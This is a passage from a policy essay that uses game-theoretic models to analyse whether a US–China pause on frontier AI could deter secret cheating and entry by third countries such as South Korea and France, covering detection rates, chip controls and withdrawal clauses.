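In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both comply or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
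- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If the other country detects a secret advance in time, it resumes its own program and both get R. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of timely detection is at least

(T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 = 32%

This is the same ratio that set the lowest discount factor in the repeated game.

Suppose that inspectors detect a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, and that the response window is w months. The probability that they detect it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, they need

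m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w

With a twelve-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors would need to find a secret program within 31 months on average.

Monitoring costs each country 27m in the example. Neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating, C − R = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or one detection every 18 months on average. The agreement can deter cheating at an acceptable cost only if

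0.383 / w ≤ 1.5 / 27

which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months.

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but if a country cheated anyway, its secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries accepted the largest burden they would tolerate to improve detection, a secret advance would succeed 51 percent of the time at the start of the pause. Reducing this to 10 percent would impose a burden of about 5.2 on each country, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government might refuse to stake its security on its rival calculating the odds correctly.

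### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop improving their most capable models but keep building data centers for their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns in research, so the follower's capacity for research doubles only once a year. A secret program that starts two years into the pause begins at the same capability as one that starts on the first day, but has four times the research capacity. It therefore catches up sooner:

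| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Slowest average detection that deters cheating (months) | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the agreement stops being worthwhile. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country's payoff after paying for them would be only 0.70, compared with 1.0 from an open race. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, much longer than the agreement would remain worthwhile.

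The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Response window at the start (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never holds |
| Follower has 42% of the leader's research capacity instead of 13% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | Never holds |
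| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never holds |

If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the response window depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, an agreement becomes possible when monitoring costs half as much. The agreement would then last about five months by Gan's formula.

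Overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until a 36-month pause ends. The follower gets ahead, but the leader has so much more research capacity that it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it lets the follower break into the leader's military networks.

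Supporters of Plan A are less worried about hidden projects. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open projects. This argument works while open development continues, but during a pause a hidden project only has to reach a fixed level. By Gan's formula, a country six months behind would need about two years to reach it with 1 percent of the leader's computing power, even if it learned nothing from the leader.

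### Norwegian cement makers and spare capacity

Norway's cement makers also agreed to only a partial limit, which covered their sales in Norway but not their production capacity. According to *On the Workings of a Cartel* (Röller and Steen, 2006), they sold their cement through a common sales office from 1923. The office decided how much cement to sell in Norway and gave each company a share based on its capacity, so a company could raise its quota by building a bigger plant.

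Steen and Sorgard (1999), in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian cement market*, use "semicollusion" to mean cooperating on prices while competing on capacity. From 1955 to 1968, Norwegian cement production rose by 150 percent while Norwegian consumption rose by 50 percent. The companies exported what they couldn't sell at home, at prices below the cost of making it.

Röller and Steen attribute the overbuilding to the rule that tied each company's quota to its capacity. Companies needed government permission to expand until the mid-1950s, so the overbuilding began only then. The three remaining companies merged in 1968 and closed their excess capacity during the 1970s. The US and China can't merge, so they would have to agree on capacity in advance.

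An AI agreement that limited capability but not computing power would leave both countries free to compete over chips. They might do so without intending to cheat, because data centers earn money from customers, whereas the cement makers lost money on their exports. But every new data center would make a later secret advance faster.

Röller and Steen cite work by Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showing that firms may keep excess capacity to support collusion. A firm with spare capacity can retaliate against a cheater by flooding the market. Spare chips would similarly let a country race harder if the other cheated, but they would help less if the cheater had already used its own to gain a decisive lead.

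The two countries could slow the loss of time by also limiting computing power. If computing power stopped growing, the follower in Gan's model would always need twelve months to catch up. But both countries would lose revenue, and the follower might still get more from its existing chips.

### A race that ends when someone wins

Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds. In each round there is some chance that one country develops AGI, which ends the game, so nobody can punish a cheater afterwards. The countries can develop AGI carefully or speed up, but they can't pause as they can in Gan's model, and one of them eventually builds it.

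As in the one-shot version, being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. Speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent but lowers both countries' payoffs by 1. If both hold back, each expects a payoff of 6. A country that speeds up alone until AGI arrives expects 6.6, and if both speed up, each expects 5.

Suppose that the other country notices after one round and speeds up too. The cheater then benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that round. If we ignore any income before AGI, cheating doesn't pay as long as the chance that AGI has not arrived before the response is at least

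(6.6 − 6) / (6.6 − 5) = 37.5%

This is again (T − C) / (T − R). A government would have little reason to cheat if it expected AGI to take years and its rival to respond within months.

Income before AGI could reverse this result. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, cooperation depends mainly on whether the countries earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by racing. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country earns 0.1 more per round by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Over the nine rounds that pass on average before AGI, the country earns an extra 0.9, which nearly offsets the loss of 1 from a race. The head start is worth another 0.16, so the country cheats.

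A limit on frontier AI would probably reduce income, since companies can charge more for better models, but Gan assumes that a pause saves money. Of the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating, 0.6 comes from lower development costs. If lost sales cancelled this saving, C would fall to 1.9, and the necessary chance of detection would rise from 32 to 59 percent. The agreement would then need a response window of about 27 months, so it could not begin.

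### Cheaters that keep their head start

Gan assumes that timely detection puts a cheater back on equal terms with its rival. Aarne and Petrie assume that the cheater keeps some of its head start, so the agreement in their model holds only if the cheater's chance of winning stays below 74 percent.

This limit depends on the assumptions that a race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating. The 10 percent figure is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the limit falls to 56 percent.

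The limit also depends on treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. If defeat is worth half as much as cooperating, and the other numbers stay the same, the limit falls from 74 to 61 percent.

A lasting head start would also shorten the agreement in Gan's example. If a country caught in time still ends up with 60 percent of strategic control instead of 50, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises only from 32 to 36 percent. But the last date at which the agreement can be sustained moves up from month 18.9 to between months 14 and 15.

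Aarne and Petrie think special AI chips could keep a cheater's advantage small. Chips that only report what they are doing would let the other country respond quickly, but if the agreement broke down, both countries could immediately turn large numbers of unrestricted chips to dangerous work.

Chips that block forbidden work would prevent most cheating. But a country that bypassed the restriction could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. A single software flaw might unlock many chips at once, and that risk may make governments less willing to sign.

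### Inspections that expose secrets

Governments that don't intend to cheat might still refuse inspections because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, inspections that prove compliance can also threaten a state's security. The Belfer Center's notice of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that monitoring might reveal capabilities the agreement doesn't cover.

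Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not the risk of exposing secrets. In his example, the agreement could not begin if the total cost were about 74 percent higher. A government that weighed the loss of secrets equally with the expense of inspections would be doubling the cost, so it would refuse to sign.

Chips that report only whether a country is following the rules could reduce this danger, but each country would have to trust that the other had not built in a way to cheat or spy. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs don't match. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor, though both would have to trust the casing that protects the processors.

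Openness about research could also help a cheater. If both countries shared their latest algorithms to show that they were complying, a hidden project could use them too. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. This is a reason to inspect computing power closely while keeping algorithms secret.

### Whether fear would stop a government from cheating

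Two governments that signed an agreement because they feared advanced AI might still have a reason to build it in secret. Fear might lead them to agree on a lower limit without removing the advantage of exceeding it.

A simple model shows how far each argument holds. Suppose that AI of capability k is worth bk to each country, and that the danger from the most capable AI in existence costs each of them rk²/2. A more frightened government has a higher r. If both comply, the best limit for them is b/r. Now suppose that one country secretly exceeds this limit by an amount e, and gains an extra ge in power over its rival. Near the limit, the ordinary benefit of more capable AI and the added danger cancel out, so the cheater's net gain is

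ge − re²/2

This is largest when e = g/r, where it equals g²/2r. With b = 2 and g = 1, the results are:

| Cost of danger (r) | Best shared limit | Most profitable secret excess | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Fear reduces the temptation to cheat but does not quite remove it. However, if hiding a project lowers the payoff from cheating by 0.2, a government in the last row has no reason to cheat, while governments in the first two rows still do. Frightened governments would also be tempted by smaller breaches, which are harder to detect.

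A government might keep its word to protect its reputation. Finke considers this the main reason to comply if neither side can stop the other's AI development directly. In Gan's example, if a country that cheated lost 0.35 in trade and trust whether or not it succeeded, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32 to 16 percent. But a country with a decisive lead in AI might no longer need other countries' trust. Finke is uncertain whether states with and without advanced AI would still gain from trading with each other.

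The leader and the follower may also differ in how tempted they are to cheat. A comment in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an online discussion of Plan A, argues that the country falling behind has more reason to want a deal. But it may have less reason to keep one that freezes its disadvantage. In Gan's example, if the leader has 60 percent of strategic control both under the agreement and in a race, deterring the leader takes a 17 percent chance of detection, while deterring the follower takes 43 percent. The last supportable date falls to month 2.9. In the basic model, by contrast, the leader was harder to satisfy because the agreement gave it no reward for being ahead.

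### Whether the other country would resume the race

All of these models depend on the cheated country responding, and Aarne and Petrie assume that it will. They treat defeat as no better than catastrophe, so a country that fell behind would lose nothing by racing. Greater danger then always makes the agreement more stable. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating, neither country cheats once a race is more than about 33 percent likely to end in catastrophe. They concede that this isn't realistic, since a country almost certain to win could slow down and make its own program safer.

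In Gan's model, the country that falls behind still values its survival, so a higher risk of catastrophe can make the threat to resume racing not credible. In the milder example above, the leader would still resume racing after a breach. But the simulation behind the catch-up times implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of risk, the leader would stay paused even after a breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower from cheating.

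The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, when the response window becomes too short. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

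The incentive to cheat also depends on the source of the danger. In Gan's example, cheating would not pay if one country's secret program were at least 34 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by itself, even if the other country never responded. If the danger came mostly from two countries racing, a cheater could expect its rival to back down. Two governments that both call AI dangerous may therefore behave very differently, depending on whether they fear AI itself or the race to build it.

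A head start for the cheater could further weaken the other country's threat to race in response. With Gan's numbers, the cheated country would do better to stay paused if it expected to get less than a third of strategic control by racing.

Even a government willing to respond might take too long. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between detecting a breach and resuming work moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If the delay were longer than about five months, the agreement could never begin.

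The two countries could punish cheating without racing. Thezvi's blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A as including a version of "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would threaten to destroy the other's AI computing power. Carrying out the threat would slow the cheater down instead of speeding both countries up, but it could start a war.

Finke notes that under some proposals, each country would hold a digital key to the other's AI infrastructure. A country that detected cheating could then respond less violently, by withholding its key to shut down the other's chips. It would probably be more willing to do this than to resume a dangerous race, although the cheater could retaliate by withholding its own key. Withholding a key would not shut down smuggled chips in an undeclared data center, so inspectors would still have to find those chips.

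## What fast followers would do to a US–China agreement

Even if inspectors could stop the United States and China from cheating, a third country could develop frontier AI while they held back. Gan's model leaves this out because it contains only two countries. A fast follower is a state or firm outside the agreement that can reach the members' level soon after them and at lower cost. It could end the agreement by overtaking the members, and it could weaken the agreement well before then by giving them a reason to cheat early.

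### Which countries could catch up?

The gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones mainly shows how far apart the United States and China are, because the best closed models are mostly American and the best open ones mostly Chinese. Analysts often use this gap to measure followers' progress, but third countries are further behind.

The French company Mistral launched its Large 4 model in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 38 points on an index of general ability and ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware). At least five Chinese open models scored higher. One of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is about the same size but scored 46 and cost $0.13 per test task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4.

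Mistral claimed the highest score of any model on one test of cybersecurity skills. The leading American models scored close to zero, apparently because they refused many of the tasks. An outsider's model could therefore be dangerous in one field while trailing the frontier overall, and a limit based on general ability might not cover it.

South Korea has a government program to develop a domestic AI model. In August 2026 the government cut the field from four teams to three, dropping the startup Motif Technologies despite its strong test results (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif's model had scored 47 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, when the top American model scored 63. In January the best Korean model scored 32 and the best American one 51 (이, Newspim, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*).

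If the January and August scores are comparable, Korea's best model in August was weaker than the best American model of January, so it was more than seven months behind. The top score rose by 12 points over those months, and at that rate a 16-point gap corresponds to about nine months. A lag of nine months to a year seems plausible, although index points are a crude measure of progress.

OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that by August, Epoch AI, an American research group, had listed notable 2026 models from only the United States, China and South Korea. Japan, India and the Gulf states also have national AI programs, but had no models on the list. The Gulf states may matter more than this suggests, because they have the money and energy to build large data centers quickly.

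Computing power is the outsiders' main weakness. According to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. It used 3,000 older H200 chips for the previous version. The South Korean government planned to raise its support from 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000 in the second half of 2026.

American companies, by contrast, are building data centers that use a gigawatt of power. If each chip and its cooling need about 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt is enough for 500,000 chips. Mistral trained its best model on less than 1 percent of that number. It plans to have up to 1 gigawatt of its own by 2030, and VentureBeat puts Mistral's spending on data centers at €4 billion.

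The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a follower can get with fewer chips than the leaders. By a rough calculation, 1,000 B200 chips running at half their maximum speed could do all the training for its R1 model in three weeks. But China would be a member of the proposed agreement, and its government could order DeepSeek to stop, which it couldn't do with Mistral or a Korean laboratory.

### What a freeze would do to followers

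As long as the United States and China keep advancing, a country that follows twelve months behind them never catches up. If they freeze their models at an agreed level, the follower has a fixed target, but it also loses its supply of new ideas to copy.

Gan's catch-up formula includes both effects. For a follower that had been keeping pace, it can be written as

catch-up time = lag × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

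where u is the follower's progress from diffusion relative to its progress from its own research. Suppose a country is twelve months behind and u is 4, so that four-fifths of its progress comes from diffusion. It would need

12 × 5 × ln 5 / 4 = 24 months

to reach the frozen level. This matches Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years, although their figure is a judgment and the value of u here is an assumption.

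Extending the formula to other conditions gives very different times for the same country:

| Condition | Months to reach the frozen level |
|---|---|
| A member releases a model at that level for anyone to download | 0 |
| The follower's computing power doubles every six months | 17 |
| No change | 24 |
| Chip controls halve the follower's own research | 33 |
| Better secrecy halves diffusion | 33 |
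| Complete secrecy ends diffusion | 60 |

Released models matter most because followers can build on them instead of starting from their own best work. A country could already download MiMo-V2.6-Pro and start eight points ahead of Mistral. The two members would have to stop releasing advanced models some time before they reached the limit, or outsiders would be only slightly behind when the freeze began.

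South Korea has given up some of this help to become more independent. It dropped Naver Cloud from its program amid allegations that the company had used foreign technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). This may have slowed the program, but it rewards companies for building research skills they would need once there was nothing left to copy. If u were 1 instead of 4, a country twelve months behind would catch up in about 17 months even without more computing power.

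A follower that catches up would not necessarily pull ahead quickly. In the example with no growth in computing power, the follower is advancing at only a fifth of its original speed when it reaches the frozen level, so the members might have months to notice and respond. They would have less time if the follower was buying chips quickly or hiring American and Chinese researchers whom the freeze had left without work.

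Lowering the limit also puts it within reach of more outsiders. A thousand B200 chips could pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in about five days, so South Korea and Mistral already have enough chips to breach it. The same chips would need 14 years to reach 10^27. A lower limit gives a wider safety margin, but the members would have to watch many more countries and companies.

Even a high limit might not keep outsiders away for long, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take a twenty-seventh as many in three years. A thousand chips could then train it in about six months. A freeze on research in the two leading countries would probably slow this decline, but it would not stop outsiders from making their own improvements.

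### Who controls the supply of chips

The members' best chance of stopping an outsider is probably to deny it chips, but they don't control the whole supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory they use.

These companies depend on each other, unlike the nuclear suppliers, who competed to sell similar reactors. A country that wants to make its own advanced AI chips needs ASML's machines, so ASML alone could hold it back for years by refusing to sell them. The United States and China could therefore prevent new chip factories by winning over only the Dutch government.

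Stopping sales of finished chips would be harder, because both American companies such as Nvidia and Chinese ones such as Huawei would have to refuse to sell them. The members would also have to find chips that outsiders already owned. Finke notes that one company completed a frontier data center in about four months, although the fastest planned time for a gigawatt site is twelve months. A country that already had the chips might be ready to train a frontier model before the members agreed on a response.

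The countries that control the inputs are also hard to exclude. South Korea is the strongest state-backed entrant and the main source of fast memory. If the members denied it chips, it could withhold the memory they need for their own chips. The Netherlands is in the European Union with France, and VentureBeat reports that ASML uses Mistral's models to diagnose faults in its machines. China would find it awkward to negotiate export rules with Taiwan, whose government it doesn't recognize.

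Denying chips to outsiders could make them try harder to develop their own AI. When South Korea announced its August results, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said other countries' export controls had made a powerful domestic model more important for national security and economic independence. He was discussing a larger program to build such a model, according to OhmyNews. Upstage, one of the remaining teams, was already working with FuriosaAI, a Korean maker of AI chips. A US–China agreement would give more governments the same motive, and some could afford to act on it.

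### Adding an entrant to the repeated game

The basic model assumes that cooperation can continue forever if neither member cheats. Suppose instead that each period an outsider catches up with probability e and ends the agreement. From then on, both members race and get R.

The value of complying, V, is

V = C + δ(1 − e)V + δeR / (1 − δ)

The middle term covers the case in which no outsider arrives, and the last term covers the case in which one does. Subtract R / (1 − δ), the value of racing forever, from both sides. This leaves the extra value of cooperating:

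V − R / (1 − δ) = (C − R) / [1 − δ(1 − e)]

A cheater gets T for one period and R afterwards, so its extra value is T − R. Complying is worth at least as much as cheating when

(C − R) / [1 − δ(1 − e)] ≥ T − R

which rearranges to

δ(1 − e) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The threat of entry therefore has the same effect as impatience. A member with δ = 0.8 that expects a 25 percent chance of entry each period behaves like a member with δ = 0.6 that expects no entry. Ivaldi and colleagues' condition for a cartel facing drastic innovation has the same form.

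If cheating goes unseen for L periods, δ(1 − e) has to be raised to the power L, as δ was in the basic model. With C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.8, the highest chance of entry the agreement can survive is:

| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | Cheating unseen for 1 period | 2 periods | 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 11.6% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 16.7% | Fails without entry | Fails without entry |
| 10 | 2.8% | Fails without entry | Fails without entry |

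If a secret advance would be nearly decisive, even a small chance of an outsider entering could break the agreement. Better inspections would help by shortening the time that cheating goes undetected, though they would not stop the outsider.

An agreement that meets the condition can still end, even if both members comply throughout, because an outsider may enter. If the chance of entry is 10 percent each period, the chance that no outsider enters in ten periods is only 35 percent.

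The condition also allows too high a chance of entry if the outsider can enter only because of the freeze. Suppose the members would stay ahead of everyone by racing, but an outsider that overtook them during a freeze would leave each with 0 per period instead of 1. The highest tolerable chance of entry then falls from 37.5 to 16.7 percent when T is 5, and from 2.8 to 1.8 percent when T is 10. For this reason, a government that worries about third countries may prefer to keep racing even if it trusts its rival.

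In reality, the chance of entry would change over time. It might be close to zero in the first year of a freeze, then rise quickly as followers approached the frozen level. The members could anticipate this, as the railways could anticipate the thawing of the Great Lakes. If they knew exactly when an outsider would arrive, they would face the last-round problem and might start racing immediately, so some uncertainty about the date helps to hold the agreement together.

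Members might also use the text of the agreement to plan for an outsider's entry. Finke suggests letting a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and his main example is an outsider obtaining enough chips for a training run at the limit. He recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center. Without a withdrawal clause, a member might argue that the outsider's progress was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving a treaty under international law.

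A withdrawal clause lets the members respond to an outsider without cheating. But it also gives an excuse to a member that wants to leave, since some country will usually be building a large data center. The members would need to agree beforehand how many chips an outsider must have before either of them can withdraw.

### Admit the outsider, block it or pay it

The members could reduce the chance of entry by admitting the outsider, preventing it from catching up or paying it to hold back. Each option has drawbacks, which can weaken the agreement.

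Suppose that removing a chance of entry e costs each member x per period. A secret cheater would have to keep paying x to avoid suspicion, so both C and T fall by x. Payments stop once the members are racing, so R stays the same. The incentive constraint becomes

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R − x)

Paying makes the agreement easier to sustain than leaving the outsider alone if

x < e(T − R)

With T = 5, R = 1 and a 10 percent chance of entry, each member can usefully spend up to 0.4 per period, or up to 1.2 if the chance rises to 30 percent. With δ = 0.8, the agreement fails if the cost exceeds 1.5 per period, whatever the chance of entry. If T is 10, it fails if the cost exceeds 0.25.

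**Admission** would give the outsider a reason to help preserve the limit, as it did for new railways in the 1880s. But the original members would have to share control and might get less from cooperating. If this lowered C from 3 to 2.5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.625, the same as with a 20 percent chance of entry. By this measure, admitting South Korea would be worthwhile if, left outside, it had a more than 20 percent chance of ending the agreement in a given period. France might then ask to join on the same terms.

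**Blocking** works best if the outsider expects the members to follow through. In the economics of entry deterrence, a firm may threaten to fight any newcomer with low prices but prefer to share the market when one arrives. Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that the firm can make its threat believable by first investing in capacity that makes a price war cheaper to fight.

For example, suppose a firm earns 6 if it has the market to itself, 3 if it shares the market with a newcomer and 2 if it fights the newcomer. The newcomer can expect it to share. But if the firm first spends 1.5 on equipment that pays for itself only in a fight, it would earn 1.5 by sharing and still earn 2 by fighting, so it would fight. A newcomer that expected to lose money in a fight would stay out, leaving the firm with 4.5.

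The United States and China could do something similar by keeping data centers and research teams ready to resume work. A company might then see little profit in passing the limit, because the members could soon offer something better. A government that wanted AI for its own defense might go ahead anyway, since a model can be useful without being the best. Spare data centers would also help either member advance faster in secret, so preparing to deter outsiders would make the members more dangerous to each other.

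The two members might also disagree about who should do the blocking. Richard Gilbert and Xavier Vives found in 1986 that firms already in a market won't necessarily leave it to each other to keep newcomers out. In their model, firms keep a newcomer out by producing a lot, and each is willing to do this because it earns money from what it sells. Michael Waldman showed in 1987 that firms can still do too little if they are unsure how much is enough.

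Data centers resemble the output in Gilbert and Vives's model because each country earns money from its own, but a country earns no money by pressuring an ally. Suppose that stopping South Korea is worth 2 to each member, but the United States would lose 3 from damaged relations. The United States wouldn't do it alone. Both members would gain if China paid the United States between 1 and 2, but China might hope that the United States would act without being paid. The two governments also don't know how close each outsider is, so Waldman's problem would probably arise too.

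**Payment** avoids a confrontation but encourages other countries to start AI programs so that they can be paid to stop. In the example with T = 5, the two members can together afford 3 per period, which would pay only four outsiders if each wanted 0.75.

### Sharing technology to keep others out

Money may also fail because the outsider can't trust the members to keep paying. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), considers a bargain in which a leader shares some of its technology with a laggard that agrees not to develop the most powerful kind. The paper compares this with the NPT's offer of help with nuclear energy.

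In the model, two states do research, and each discovery they make might be transformative AI. The first state to reach it gets a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also risks accidents that harm both states. In the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes its research, both go back to racing.

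In Stafford and Trager's model, whether the two states keep the bargain depends on the distance between them. In one example, the bargain works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader has so little to fear that it would rather stop sharing. This "Goldilocks effect", as they call it, appears only in part of the model. When ordinary advances bring little benefit, for instance, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything.

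A bigger prize can make the bargain easier to reach. If the loss from coming second falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, there is no distance at which both sides would accept. The laggard would accept the bargain however close behind it was, but the leader would no longer be worried enough about losing to share anything.

Cash payments can fail where sharing technology works, because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will resume racing before it falls that far behind. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, so the two never make a deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise.

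A complete US–China freeze would change both results. If the leaders made no new discoveries, sharing one older discovery after another would gradually bring the outsider up to their level. Cash might work better than it does in the model, because the outsider would not fall further behind while it waited. The leaders could also let outsiders use their AI models over the internet without showing them how to build one. Sharing discoveries suits an agreement that slows the two leaders or restricts frontier AI to them, but not one that freezes their progress.

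Monitoring might be less of an obstacle here than between the members. Stafford and Trager find that some bargains hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard complies because research is expensive and risky, while the shared technology is free. Such bargains are more likely to hold when transformative AI is still far off. An outsider that thought it was a few months from overtaking the members would have much more reason to cheat.

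Sharing AI technology could also help recipients build what the agreement is meant to keep from them, as civilian nuclear assistance helped India carry out its first nuclear test. Stafford and Trager note evidence that countries receiving such assistance were more likely to pursue weapons. They also cite a finding that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons program, though countries that didn't want weapons may have been more willing to join. AI know-how is probably harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts than nuclear reactors and enrichment plants, so the US and China might be wiser to offer access to finished models instead.

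### Would an outside threat bring the members together?

A common enemy might give the United States and China more reason to cooperate. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, considers criminals and terrorists as such an enemy. Kyle Chan argues that both countries want to stop AI-assisted attacks on their infrastructure. He proposes that they share information about attempted misuse and adopt common safety guidelines, so that attackers can't choose the country with the weaker rules.

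In the repeated game, this argument works only if the members can defeat the outside threat together. Suppose that cooperation lets them stop it, and that this is worth 1 to each of them per period. A secret cheater also benefits until the other member catches it, so both C and T rise by 1. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes the agreement easier to sustain. But if the members can't stop the outsider and it has a 25 percent chance of ending the agreement each period, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the agreement becomes harder to sustain.

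The earlier cases fit this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons while they could still stop many of them. Saudi Arabia and Russia could not keep shale companies out of the oil market, and that competition contributed to their quarrel in 2020. Two cases can't prove the rule, and both pairs of countries also had other reasons for what they did.

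The United States and China could cooperate more easily against terrorists than against a third state. Neither government wants terrorists to have dangerous AI, and each can do much to prevent it by controlling its own companies' models. But France, Japan and South Korea are American allies, so China might fear a frontier laboratory in one of those countries that the United States would welcome.

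Some participants doubt that even a shared fear of terrorists would be enough. Michael O'Hanlon expects efforts to control misuse to succeed only if the major powers already act with a common purpose, which makes cooperation a condition for meeting the threat, not a result of it. Qi Haotian supports cooperation but warns against "technological exclusion" and wants US–China projects to help developing countries build their own capacity. His position would be hard to reconcile with an agreement to keep frontier AI from everyone else. People who join such dialogues also probably favor cooperation more than their governments do.

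### Cheating through a third state

A member could also use an outsider to get around the agreement. It might supply a friendly country with chips, money and researchers, let a laboratory there exceed the limit, and receive a copy of the resulting model. Inspectors would find no violation in the member's own data centers.

The member would have to share the advance with its partner, so it would gain less than by cheating at home. But it would also be less likely to face punishment, because the other member would have to show who was behind the project. Suppose that a country cheating at home gets 5 if it succeeds and has a 60 percent chance of the other member catching it in time, which leaves it with 1. Its expected payoff is

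0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6

This is less than the 3 it gets by complying. If it cheats through a partner, it might get only 4 but have a 25 percent chance of the other member catching it:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25

An agreement that deters cheating at home could therefore encourage members to cheat abroad. In this example, deterring cheating abroad would require at least a one-in-three chance of proving the member's involvement in time.

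The partner might not stay under the member's control. Pakistan, for example, became a nuclear supplier itself. A country that had built a frontier model with American or Chinese help could likewise sell it, or keep improving it after its sponsor wanted to stop. This risk should make both members more cautious about giving such help, especially if they fear AI itself and not just each other.

Suspicion could damage the agreement almost as much as cheating. American companies invest in data centers around the world, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. If a laboratory in the Gulf used American chips to pass the limit, Beijing might suspect Washington of helping even if Washington had known nothing about it. A member could also secretly help an outsider to give itself grounds to use Finke's withdrawal clause.

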